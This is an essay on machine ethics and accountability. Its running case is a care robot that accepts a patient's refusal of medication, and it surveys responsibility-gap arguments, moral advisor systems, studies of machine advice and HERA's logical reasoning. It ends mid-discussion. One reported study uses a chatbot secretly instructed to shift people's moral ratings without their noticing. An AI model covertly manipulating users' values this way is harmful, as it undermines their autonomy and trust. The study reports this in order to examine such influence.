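# Can explanation and disambiguation make an autonomous artificial agent ethically accountable?

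## Autonomy, accountability and the responsibility gap

Machine ethics draws on philosophy and computer science to study how machines should act when their actions affect people's interests or rights. Part of the field concerns artificial agents that act without a human approving each step, such as care robots, self-driving cars and software assistants. When such an agent causes harm, people want to know why it acted that way and who must answer for it. Some researchers hope to meet both demands by building agents that explain their moral choices and ask for clarification when an instruction or situation is unclear (disambiguation). Whether this can work depends on what accountability consists of and which part of it a machine's autonomy puts at risk.

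Suppose a care robot works nights in a nursing home, where one nurse covers two floors. At nine it brings a patient her heart tablet, and she says "not now". The robot can remind her again, accept the refusal, or notify the nurse. Repeated reminders become pestering, and a patient of sound mind has the right to refuse treatment. If the robot accepts the refusal, the missed dose may harm her. Calling the nurse takes the nurse away from someone else and overrides a decision that the patient may regard as her own. It is also unclear whether "not now" is a refusal or a request to come back in half an hour.

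Suppose the robot accepts the refusal, records the dose as declined and moves on. By morning the patient is in hospital, and her daughter asks who decided this. The nurse was on the other floor and knew nothing about it. The manager bought the robot after a successful trial. The engineers never wrote a rule for this situation. The robot had adjusted its own settings over months on the ward, where repeated reminders mostly upset patients and rarely got them to take their tablets. It can produce a sentence saying that the patient declined and that it respected her choice. Who must answer for the decision?

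### Two senses of autonomy

In engineering, autonomy is the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without human direction. The robot on the night shift has more of it than one that waits for the nurse to confirm each choice. Philosophers who write about moral responsibility usually use the word for a person's capacity to govern herself by weighing considerations and acting on the decision she reaches. A system can run for months without human intervention and lack this capacity. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, calls the engineering sense negative and the philosophical sense positive, and treats only positive autonomy as a condition of moral responsibility.

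The line is less sharp than it seems, because the care robot does compare options in some fashion, and some philosophers call that deciding. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) uses a functionalist account of the mind, which defines mental states by their causal roles. On this account, a system is an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it requires things to be, and the capacity to intervene when the two don't match. Köhler thinks that even AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably qualifies. The care robot would too, because it registers that the tablet is still in the cup, has the goal of getting it swallowed, and acts on the difference. Köhler calls such systems minimal agents and puts them in the same class as animals and children. Moral agents also have whatever capacities responsibility requires. Köhler takes no position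 on what those are but assumes, like most writers on the subject, that current AI lacks some of them.

The handbook chapter suggests that an agent can be responsible only if other people's praise and blame can affect it, mentally or physically. This condition is not sufficient, since a dog feels pain but nobody holds it responsible for knocking over a vase. Present machines seem to fail even this condition. The care robot, for example, is unaffected when the daughter shouts at it. The chapter leaves open that later machines might meet the condition. Calling today's robot autonomous in the technical sense does not imply that it has free will or moral agency.

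### What accountability requires

"Accountability" has an even looser everyday meaning. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that people used it for almost anything good about government, and proposed a narrow definition for the study of European institutions. AI researchers have since adopted this definition. It describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body to whom the actor owes an account, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The care robot meets some parts of this definition much better than others.

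Several forums may demand an account, including the daughter, a health inspectorate, a disciplinary tribunal for nurses or a court. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, in which different forums want different information and apply different standards. A court would ask whether the home met its legal duties, the tribunal whether the nurse worked as a competent nurse should, and the daughter perhaps why nobody rang her. One explanation from the robot is unlikely to satisfy them all.

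Treating the robot as the actor is harder. For Bovens, the actor is an individual or an organisation with a formal or informal obligation to come forward. The robot keeps a record because engineers designed it to. If it stopped, that would be a malfunction, and any breach of duty would be the home's or the maker's. The robot did, however, accept a refusal, and a forum can examine that conduct.

An explanation is an account of why the system chose what it did, while a justification is a claim that the choice was right, based on the norms or values it served. "She said 'not now', and reminders seldom help" explains the robot's choice, while "a competent adult may refuse treatment" justifies it. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, held that an AI would need far more serious moral autonomy than anyone currently attributes to such systems in order to explain its reasoning. Language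 models now produce both explanations and justifications on request, so the claim no longer holds for output. It still has some force for justification, because a person who justifies herself is committed to the norm she cites, and it is doubtful that the robot is committed to anything.

The forum must also be able to question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. This is easier with a robot that can answer follow-up questions than with one that leaves only a log. Passing judgement, however, requires nothing from the robot, because the inspectorate can declare the choice wrong whatever kind of thing the robot is.

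The robot fits Bovens's definition of accountability least well on consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of sanctions because without it an actor merely provides information and commits itself to nothing. Sanctions can be informal, such as bad publicity or a minister's resignation. The nurse could lose her licence and the home could pay a fine. The home can retrain or scrap the robot, but the robot has no stake in either outcome. Bovens reports that some scholars would leave out sanctions and require only reporting, justification and debate. Under that looser definition, a robot that could explain and debate its conduct well enough would come close to being accountable, which seems to be a reason to keep the stricter one.

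*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI system as a "proxy actor" and the reasons it generates as the account that a forum examines, without claiming that the system has moral agency. The researchers gave three language models further training on rules of thumb about fairness, including a version rewritten to favour breaking the norm. Models trained on the rewritten rules produced justifications based on self-interest, whereas the original models' justifications were based on safety. Such an account is useful mainly for what it reveals about earlier choices, such as which data the developers used. A forum can use it to question the developers, who must still answer for those choices.

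Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency, control and consultation, which are easy to confuse with it in a machine. Transparency is only a prerequisite, because publishing a log does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it. Control is broader than accountability and includes ways of directing a robot in advance, such as an off switch or a standing order, that require no explanation. Accountability is also retrospective. Bovens classes asking people what they want before a decision as consultation, which lacks the elements of justification, judgement and consequences. By that test, a robot that asks the patient "Do you mean later, or not at all?" is consulting her. Her answer may help it choose better, but no one has yet given an account of the decision.

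Once the robot is ruled out as the accountable party, the forum must still decide which humans to hold to account. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. So many people handle a decision that outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what. The forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account, or it can start at the top and let the director take the blame for everyone below. It can also pick any member to answer for all, which Bovens thinks is appropriate only in special cases such as small cabinets. Finally, it can judge each person by her own contribution. Bovens considers this last strategy the most morally adequate, but it also needs the most information about who did what.

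### Attributability, answerability and blameworthiness

Judging people by their own contribution raises the question of what makes someone responsible in the first place, and philosophers divide that notion further. On a division associated with the philosopher David Shoemaker, an action is *attributable* to a person when it expresses her character or commitments. She is *answerable* for it when others can rightly ask her for the reasons behind it. She is *blameworthy* when she is a fitting target of blame or sanction. (Some philosophers use "accountability" for blameworthiness, which invites confusion with the relation that Bovens describes.)

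A person can be responsible in some of these senses but not others. If the nurse had muted the robot's alerts because she disliked interruptions, she would be responsible in all of them. The manager who chose the robot after careful trials may well owe the daughter her reasons, yet deserve no blame once she has given them. Kiener (2024) points out in *AI and Responsibility* that giving reasons is more than reporting causes, which an eyewitness to an accident can do. An answerable person has to say what motivated her and what good she saw in what she did.

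*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (Constantinescu, 2025) sets out the two conditions for blameworthiness on the standard view. The control condition requires that the person had relevant control over the circumstances of her action or could choose freely among alternatives. The epistemic condition requires that she had the relevant information and could deliberate about what her action implied. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She fails the control condition and is blameless if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure. Ignorance excuses less readily than lack of control. The handbook chapter mentions a driver who runs a red light without knowing that the law forbids it. She is still responsible because knowing the rule is part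 of a driver's role. The epistemic condition therefore also covers what a person should have known.

### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines cause some harms for which no human meets the conditions for responsibility.

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had suitable control over what happened.
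2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this requirement. The operating manual specifies what the machine will do and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. If the machine runs as specified, the operator is responsible, and if it does not, the manufacturer is.
3. A learning machine changes the rules by which it acts while it is at work, in response to its surroundings.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, neither the manufacturer, the programmer nor the operator could predict or control what it did.
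5. It would be unjust to hold any of them responsible for those actions.
6. The machine is not a bearer of responsibility either.
7. So nobody is responsible, and society faces a responsibility gap.

Kneer and Christen condense the argument to two premises and a conclusion. Their first premise is the claim about the machine, which Matthias leaves largely implicit. Matthias adds that people will not give up such machines, because simpler and more predictable programs cannot do the same work.

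He gives three simple cases. A Mars vehicle learns from video images which terrain is easy to cross, and drives into a hole. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle based its decision on what it recorded on Mars. An adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting, which proves costly. An advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. The care robot is most like the lift, because months of ordinary use shaped its behaviour.

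Matthias gives several reasons why nobody could predict or control the machine, and explanation addresses only some of them. One is that neural networks are opaque. A programmer can explain a conventional program line by line while an observer checks the explanation, and people can read and correct the rules in an expert system, but a neural network stores a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly. Another reason is that a machine that learns by trial and error must make errors, so its designer has to permit them. A third is that there may be no expert present to check the machine. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, and observes that if an expert could check every result, nobody would need the program. A good explanation would reduce the opacity, but it would not help a nurse who is on the other floor,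 especially if it doesn't reach her until the morning.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. As Kneer and Christen relate it, he imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. Sparrow still thinks nobody can justly be held responsible, and he compares blaming the programmer or the commander to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. If he is right, a responsibility gap can remain even when we have a complete list of the machine's reasons.

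Matthias's argument has weaknesses. For most purposes he treats moral and legal responsibility together, although the law sometimes holds people liable without finding them at fault. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without adequate warnings. In another footnote he dismisses statistical knowledge as no useful answer to the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance doesn't rule out error. That dismissal is probably the weakest point in the article, and some of his critics challenge it.

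### Those who deny the gap

The handbook chapter argues that people can be responsible for events they cannot control once they are under way. Its example is a driver who knows that she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, but few people would excuse her, because she knew of the risk and chose to drive. According to the chapter, users of autonomous systems are in the same position. They cannot tell which accident will happen or when, but they know, or should know, what kinds are possible. A manager who sends a learning robot round with medicine can foresee that it will sometimes misread a refusal.

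This seems correct about the timing of control, since ordinary morality often requires only control over the decision to take a risk. It is less clear that the example establishes blame. The driver is at fault largely because it was unreasonable to impose that risk on cyclists. If the care robot misses fewer doses than tired staff used to, the manager who introduced it is more like a careful driver who has bad luck. The chapter allows that there may be a gap when the consequences were unforeseeable. It also argues that a gap need not be a moral disaster, since engineers can repair the system to prevent a repetition, and a community can affirm a victim's worth in other ways, such as a funeral. The daughter might fairly reply that a repair does not explain why nobody checked what her mother meant.

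Other critics look for a familiar relationship that links a human to what the machine did. Köhler discusses a proposal by Sven Nyholm, who holds that current AI acts under supervision and hence together with its supervisors. Nyholm compares this with an adult who robs a bank with a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible. Köhler agrees about who is responsible but doubts that a robot and a person can act together the way two friends go for a walk together. He prefers to regard robots as instruments, like animals that people use for their own purposes. Nyholm's comparison fits a nurse who is watching the care robot and can step in, but fits less well when she is elsewhere. Köhler's comparison works better at a distance, since a man who sets his dog on someone stays responsible when the dog is out of reach. But applying it requires deciding whether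 the nurse, the manager or the home was using the robot.

Kiener goes furthest and finds an abundance of responsibility where Matthias finds none. He proposes that a person who caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind is answerable for it, even if she was not at fault. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. If the parents ask him to account for his part in it, he owes them an answer, though a short one may be enough.

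Kiener then considers a self-driving car. Carol's software speeds the car up when its sensors detect a clear road, but it sometimes treats a brief gap in the fog as a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused it. On Kiener's view, Carol and Dan must both answer for the crash, and any testers, designers and regulators who contributed must answer for it too. A smaller contribution weakens this obligation but does not remove it.

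Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not recognise answerability without fault, and he offers his argument as an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. Even if it succeeds, it is compatible with much of Matthias's position. Carol and Dan are blameless by stipulation, so there is still no one it would be fitting to blame. Matthias introduces responsibility as either the ability to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked or being a proper object of resentment, censure and praise, and then argues from conditions that belong mostly to the second. One can consistently hold that several people must answer for what the care robot did and that none of them deserves blame.

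The remaining positions are further from the care robot's case. Constantinescu lists Christian List, who thinks that AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, as organisations do, and Daniel Tigard, who thinks there is no responsibility gap once the concepts are clear. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that gaps exist and argues that they are sometimes welcome.

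### The question in exact form

Much of this disagreement comes from people asking about different gaps. Kneer and Christen summarise a scheme by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci that distinguishes four: a gap in culpability; a gap in moral accountability, when nobody can trace or explain what a complex system did; a gap in public accountability, when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency; and a gap in active responsibility, when designers and users are not sufficiently aware of their duties or motivated to meet them. Explanation is an obvious remedy for the two accountability gaps but a much less obvious one for the culpability gap. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which sounds more like a demand for consequences than for explanations.

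The question is therefore which parts of accountability explanation and disambiguation could supply, and for whom. Bovens lists the parts, from the obligation to give an account through to the consequences. The recipient matters because the same sentence from the care robot has different effects depending on who receives it. For the daughter, the next morning, it is at best the beginning of an answer. If it had reached the nurse at nine, along with the question of what "not now" meant, it might have given her the knowledge and the chance to intervene that she lacked, and perhaps a share of the responsibility.

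## How recommending, reasoning and explaining differ

At nine, the care robot could have proposed an option to the nurse, such as reminding the patient again at half past. It could instead have told her that it had already recorded a refusal, and why. Or it could have worked out what to do and sent her nothing. Any of these might count as help with a moral dilemma, a choice in which each option goes against some moral reason that matters. But they differ in who decides and who answers for the result.

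A *recommendation* is an option that a system proposes to a human, who then decides. *Machine moral reasoning* is a procedure a system uses to work out which option is permissible or best. The same system can recommend, reason and explain itself, so the three are easy to confuse.

| | Recommending | Reasoning | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The human | The system, if it acts on its own conclusion; otherwise whoever receives the conclusion | Whoever made the choice, since explaining it does not transfer the decision |
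| What the human receives | A proposed option, with or without reasons | Perhaps nothing except the outcome | An account of a choice or proposal |
| Question answered | What should I do? | Which option is permissible or best? | Why this option? |
| What can go wrong | The human follows bad advice or ignores good advice | The system lacks a fact or weighs it badly, and nobody notices | The account comes too late, or does not report what produced the choice |
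| Who is left answerable | The human for the decision, and the adviser's makers and suppliers for the quality of the advice | If the system acts, the people who built, bought or deployed it, though philosophers dispute which | The same people as before, and perhaps anyone who got the explanation in time to intervene |

Suppose the nurse's phone shows "Suggested: remind again in 30 minutes" and a button to accept. She is busy on the other floor and presses it. The decision is hers, and she must answer for it in the morning. But the message contained no reasons. If the daughter asks why nobody came, the nurse can reply that the robot suggested waiting, but this only tells the daughter what caused the delay, not the reason for waiting. An experienced nurse can probably give a reason of her own, if she had one when she pressed the button.

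Now suppose the robot weighs the options itself, by whatever method, and concludes that it should respect the refusal. The nurse will find "dose declined" in the log if she looks. The reasoning may have been excellent, but she had no chance to correct it. She might have known that the patient had been confused since the afternoon.

In the last version, the robot acts the same way and the nurse reads its explanation at seven the next morning. The daughter and the inspectorate can question that explanation, but it came too late for the nurse to decide anything, because the patient was already in hospital.

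A system can also provide one of these kinds of help without the others. A robot could recommend whatever nurses on the ward have chosen most often, without any moral reasoning. A language model can write a plausible reason for a choice made at random. So neither sensible advice nor a fluent explanation proves that the system reasoned about the case.

### Artificial moral advisors

Researchers who want people to make the final decision have proposed artificial moral advisors, programs that help someone think through a moral choice. Indurkhya and Misztal-Radecka (2016), in *Incorporating Human Dimension in Autonomous Decision-Making on Moral and Ethical Issues*, treated this as a task for a recommender system, the kind of software that suggests films or books. Their system would suggest possible actions, each with a moral justification. Independent modules post facts, norms, analogies and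 partial arguments to a shared workspace. One of their examples is the Germanwings co-pilot who crashed a passenger plane in 2015 after hiding from his employer that he was unfit to work. One module might infer that therapists should notify the authorities about such pilots, and another that mentally ill patients would then avoid therapists.

Indurkhya and Misztal-Radecka wanted to support the user by justifying every option, and they wanted people to find those justifications intuitively persuasive. These aims can conflict. A good case for each option gives a nurse more to think about, but a system skilled at persuasion could also push her towards the option its designers prefer.

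*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin, 2023), a later proposal, divides the advisor's work into three roles: an observer that warns the user of a dilemma, an organiser that sets out the relevant information and options, and an expert that suggests ways to settle the dilemma. Someone who switches on a washing machine usually doesn't know whether the electricity grid is under strain, so they don't realise that the extra load might require a coal-fired plant. An observer connected to the grid could point out that they have a moral choice to make.

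The observer needs a test for when to give a warning. In the version that Tassella and colleagues sketch, an algorithm learns a score Q(s, a, m) for how well action a serves moral value m in situation s. It also learns Q*(s, a, m), the score the action would have if it had always earned the highest possible reward. For each value the user sets a threshold ζ(m) between 0 and 1. An action is acceptable if

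Q(s, a, m) / Q*(s, a, m) ≥ ζ(m) for every value m,

and the situation is a dilemma if no available action is acceptable. If an action scores 8.5 and 8 on two values, each out of a possible 10, it satisfies a user who demands 80% on the first and 75% on the second.

The care robot might use this test with two values, the patient's health and her right to choose. Suppose that accepting the refusal reaches 40% on health and 90% on choice, another reminder reaches 60% on both, and calling the nurse reaches 80% on health and 50% on choice. With both thresholds at 70%, every option fails and the robot reports a dilemma. With both at 60%, another reminder passes and the robot reports no dilemma, although the patient's situation is the same.

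Tassella and colleagues see this dependence on the user as a merit, because it keeps a human involved in deciding what counts as a dilemma. But it also gives considerable power to whoever sets the thresholds. If the manager lowers them to spare the nurse interruptions, she has made a moral decision about which cases the nurse hears about, and the daughter could reasonably ask the manager to defend it. The test also departs from the ordinary meaning of a dilemma, since an action can go against a moral reason and still pass.

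How much an advisor can contribute depends on why the choice is hard. Tassella and colleagues distinguish *epistemic* dilemmas, which arise because people lack information or cannot hold all of it in mind, from *ethical* ones, in which values compete. They add *ontological* dilemmas, in which the same value supports incompatible options. Their example is the mother in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, whom a Nazi guard forces to choose which of her two children will die. More information would not help her, as it could in an epistemic dilemma. The care robot's case is partly epistemic, because nobody knows what "not now" meant, and partly ethical, because health and choice might still conflict once somebody found out.

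### Recommending an option or criticising the user's own

All of these advisors present options to the user. Kennedy (2022), in *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support*, distinguishes two ways of dividing the work. In *option recommendation*, the agent lists options, recommends from the list, and explains why its recommendations are consistent with the relevant values. In *option critique*, the user first presents the option she has in mind, with any arguments for it, and the agent checks it against ethical norms. The agent may reply with questions for her to investigate. If she is considering buying a product, for example, it might ask whether the product contains disposable plastic or whether exploited workers made it.

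Kennedy is interested in cases where people act against their own values, such as environmentalists who take short-haul flights for convenience. She draws on the psychology of bias, particularly people's tendency to rely on the information in front of them and forget the rest. Questions can remind them of what they have overlooked. On the ward, if the nurse proposes to record a refusal, the agent might ask whether anyone has checked if the patient meant "later".

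Critique seems better suited to accountability than recommendation. The nurse has to form a view before the machine contributes, so when the daughter asks for reasons, the nurse has some of her own and can say how she dealt with the machine's objections. But Kennedy's paper is a conceptual model with a research roadmap, so this advantage is a hypothesis. Critique also takes time, which a nurse with two floors to cover may not have.

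Advisors built on language models raise the same design question. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that some scholars want such systems to prompt reflection and challenge people's assumptions instead of acting as moral authorities. These scholars worry that a machine applying fixed principles would often judge poorly, because moral values depend on context and change over time.

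An agent's role as an advisor may also be temporary. Kennedy notes that developers sometimes deploy an agent in a semi-automated mode so that humans can correct its recommendations, with full automation as the goal. In other projects, the human and the agent are meant to keep correcting each other. A nurse who spends six months accepting and rejecting the robot's suggestions may be training a version that will later work without her, and she ought to know which kind of project she is part of.

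### Dividing moral decisions between people and machines

In the table, a machine that advises is very different from one that decides, but it is less clear that people treat the two differently. In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) had 428 people play drone operators in a simulation. In one scenario, toxic gas was spreading from a factory, and the drone could deliver gas masks to only one place. In the other, participants chose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reached a football stadium. For each decision, they had 30 seconds to choose among three locations, for example one with an 83% chance of saving 34 people, one with a 51% chance of saving 87 and one with a 48% chance of saving 92.

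Some participants received an expert's advice and made the decision themselves (human in the loop). For the others, the expert decided and they could veto the decision (human on the loop). Everyone worked once with a supposedly human expert and once with a supposed AI, and the quality of the suggestions was kept the same.

Letting the expert decide did not significantly change how much participants trusted it or how often they went along with it. It affected only the responsibility they assigned to the AI's programmer, and the averages were almost identical, at 3.69 and 3.7 on a seven-point scale. This doesn't show that the roles are morally equivalent. Unlike a nurse on another floor, all participants were watching the screen with time to object, and the researchers had told them that they were ultimately responsible for the outcome.

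Whether the adviser was a human or an AI mattered more. On a scale from 0 to 7, participants rated the AI as more capable than the human expert (5.66 against 5.15) but less morally trustworthy (4.46 against 5.00). Many said that words such as "sincere" did not fit the AI at all. They also assigned the AI less responsibility, averaging 2.64 on the seven-point scale against 4.39 for the human expert. They gave the programmer 3.69 and the seller 3.81. Participants held themselves equally responsible whether the adviser was a human or an AI. So people seem to assign part of a machine adviser's responsibility to its makers, but this doesn't establish whether the makers deserve it.

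In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) studied an arrangement in which the machine proposes who should decide. They recruited 72 participants from their university and personal contacts. Each participant supervised two simulated firefighting robots in a burning office building. The decisions included whether to extinguish a fire before evacuating a mildly injured victim, and whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured one.

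The robots estimated how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, using regression models that the researchers had fitted to ratings from 54 other people. One robot passed every decision above 3.5 to the human, while the other passed only those above 5.0. The 54 raters had become uncomfortable with a machine making the decision when its sensitivity reached about 4.2, so the first robot was more cautious than they wanted and the second was less cautious. Participants could take a decision back from a robot or hand one over to it.

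The cautious robot left 71% of the decisions to humans and the other left 19%. Participants found the cautious one more morally trustworthy (an average of 5.81 out of 7, against 5.44) and objected less to its allocations. They also had slightly more "meaningful human control" over it, which requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that some human understand it and accept responsibility for it. Yet only 53% of participants noticed any difference between the robots, which is worrying because the standard requires a human to understand the system.

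The control scores were 51% and 47%, and part of this small gap may come from the scoring. Participants lost marks if they failed to take back decisions with a sensitivity between 4.2 and 5.0 from the more autonomous robot. They couldn't make this mistake with the cautious robot, which automatically passed those decisions to them. But the marks also reflect a real difficulty, since participants using the more autonomous robot intervened in only 27% of the allocations where the researchers thought they should.

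Participants also received one of three kinds of explanation for the allocations. All three included the situation, the options, the estimated sensitivity and who would decide. The first added nothing, the second showed how much each feature, such as the speed of the smoke, had contributed to the estimate, and the third listed possible good and bad consequences of both options. None changed trust or the control score. But participants who saw the consequences took decisions back more often, especially when the more autonomous robot kept a decision with a sensitivity above 4.1. Showing each feature's contribution had no such effect.

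Verhagen and colleagues conclude that explaining consequences leads people to take on greater moral responsibility. Their behavioural data support the narrower claim that people stepped in more, and the overall association between explanation and behaviour was weak (Cramér's V of 0.086, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one). In interviews, five of the people who had seen consequences mentioned human control and responsibility as a reason for taking over, as did four of those who had seen feature contributions. Still, it seems plausible that the nurse would respond to "a missed dose could be dangerous, but waking her again may distress her" and not to a chart of what raised the sensitivity estimate.

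### How far machine advice changes moral judgements

People say they want reasons from a moral adviser. In one study, users put moral questions to Delphi, a language model trained to answer them, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated its moral competence highly, but it fell short because it didn't justify its answers, and users hesitated to rely on such systems in future. One might therefore expect advice with reasons to influence people more than advice without them.

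Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found in *The moral authority of ChatGPT* that ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice, which influenced users' judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Users underestimated this influence. The study had 767 participants, according to *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*, a summary by the Bavarian research institute bidt.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), which later appeared as *Justification optional*, reports a larger experiment with 1,269 participants. It tested whether reasons mattered by varying whether the advice came with an argument and whether participants believed it came from a chatbot or a human moral adviser. Participants accepted advice with an argument no more readily than advice without one, whichever source they thought it came from. The researchers suggest that people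 welcome advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma.

The experiment took place in May 2023 and used answers that ChatGPT had given the previous December, so it doesn't show how persuasive current models' arguments would be. If its result holds, the nurse would be just as likely to accept the robot's suggestion without a justification as with one, so leaving it out would not make her more cautious. Reasons could still matter in the morning, when she has to explain her decision, but they would be the robot's reasons unless she had considered them when she made it.

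This result is compatible with what Verhagen and colleagues found about consequences. Their explanations described what could go well or badly under both options without recommending either, whereas an argument attached to advice supports the advised answer. Perhaps people think harder when they see both sides. The experiments differed in too many other ways to establish this, so a direct comparison would be useful.

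Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested deliberate persuasion. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to lower ratings above the midpoint and raise those below it. For four other scenarios, a control chatbot talked about something unrelated to morality.

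Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and 6.81 at follow-up. The ratings that it tried to raise went from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67, although these figures come from only 26 people. The control ratings did not change significantly. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them.

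Teng and colleagues describe these changes as large, but they are comparing people's ratings before and after the conversations. When they compared the persuasive conversations with the control conversations, the difference was 0.18 standard deviations immediately afterwards and 0.41 two weeks later. Some of the change might also be a statistical effect, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Teng and colleagues report extra analyses that rule this out, though a control group with equally extreme ratings would have been more reassuring. They did not compare conversations with and without reasons, so their experiment does not show how much the chatbot's arguments contributed.

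Influence of this kind matters more because the advice is unstable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) presented four language models with the same moral conflicts in different forms. Superficial changes in wording had little effect on the verdicts, but changing the story's point of view had a large effect. On the ward, the same model might reach different verdicts from the nurse's account of the evening and the daughter's. The way the researchers asked for a verdict changed the answers most. This includes whether the model gives its verdict before or after its explanation, a choice that a product's designers normally make and its users never see. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* adds that a model can give different judgements, with different reasons, when given the same dilemma twice.

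Telling people that advice comes from a machine only partly protects them. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people preferred the AI's advice in 27% of dilemmas at first, in 47% once its high quality was evident, and in 53.7% when the researchers hid its source. *A moral Turing test* found that people often struggled to tell AI justifications from human ones, and agreed more with those they believed were human, whoever had written them. Both results concern which advice people like or endorse, but Krügel and colleagues had already found that people can follow advice they know comes from a chatbot.

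*Robots in the moral loop* points out that most of the evidence on AI moral advisers comes from single encounters in a laboratory. A nurse would receive the robot's suggestions every night, and her habits could change quickly. In the drone simulation, 52% of participants switched away from the AI's suggestion in the first round, but only 38% in the fourth.

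## How a system derives a moral choice and the reasons for it

A language model can write a reason for a choice that some other process made. Some systems avoid this problem by computing the choice and the reason from the same formal model. Their designers write the facts of the case and the ethical rules in logic, and a program works out which actions are permissible and which of those facts and rules make them so. If any explanation could make the care robot's decision accountable, it would probably be one of this kind.

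### Calculating a verdict with HERA

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a software library that checks whether an action is morally permissible, given a model of the situation and an ethical principle. The model lists the actions open to the agent, their possible consequences and what the agent intends by each action. It also contains a number for how good or bad each action and consequence is, and an equation that determines when each consequence occurs. The principle is a logical formula, and an action is permissible if the formula is true of the situation the action produces.

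Here is a small model of the care robot at nine o'clock. To keep the calculation short, the robot has only two options, to *accept* the refusal or to *call* the nurse. There are two possible consequences: *missed* (the patient misses her dose) and *overridden* (someone overrides her decision). The equations are

missed = not call

overridden = call

so the model assumes that the nurse would get the patient to take the tablet. A missed dose has a value of −5 and avoiding it +5. Overriding her decision has a value of −1 and letting it stand +1. The two actions have no value in themselves. All these numbers are invented for the example.

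HERA's *do-no-harm principle* permits an action if it causes no bad consequence. HERA treats an action as the cause of a consequence if the consequence would not have occurred without it. If the robot calls the nurse, *overridden* is true. Setting *call* to false makes *overridden* false, so the call causes a bad consequence and the principle forbids it. If the robot accepts the refusal, the patient misses her dose and *missed* is true. Setting *accept* to false leaves *missed* true, because *call* is still false. Accepting the refusal therefore does not cause the missed dose, and the principle permits it.

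The *utilitarian principle* leads to the opposite result. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that permits an action only if no reachable outcome has a higher total value. Calling the nurse avoids the missed dose but overrides the decision, for a total value of 5 − 1 = 4. Accepting the decision has a total value of −5 + 1 = −4.

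| | Accept the refusal | Call the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Utilitarian | Impermissible (total −4) | Permissible (total 4) |

### Sufficient and necessary reasons

Early versions of HERA gave verdicts without reasons. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney added a way to read the reasons off the formula. Formulas get long even in small cases, so their method looks for the shortest parts that matter instead of printing the whole formula.

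A *sufficient reason* is a minimal set of facts that together guarantee the verdict. Logicians call it a *prime implicant*, a string of simple statements joined by "and" that entails the formula but would no longer entail it if we removed any of them. A *necessary reason* is a minimal statement whose falsity would reverse the verdict. It corresponds to a *prime implicate*, a string of simple statements joined by "or" that follows from the formula but would no longer follow if we removed any of them.

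Take the verdict that do-no-harm permits accepting the refusal. An action can only cause things that actually happen, and if the robot accepts, two things happen: the patient misses her dose and her decision stands. The formula therefore reduces to

(the missed dose is not bad OR accepting does not cause it)

AND

(her decision standing is not bad OR accepting does not cause it to stand).

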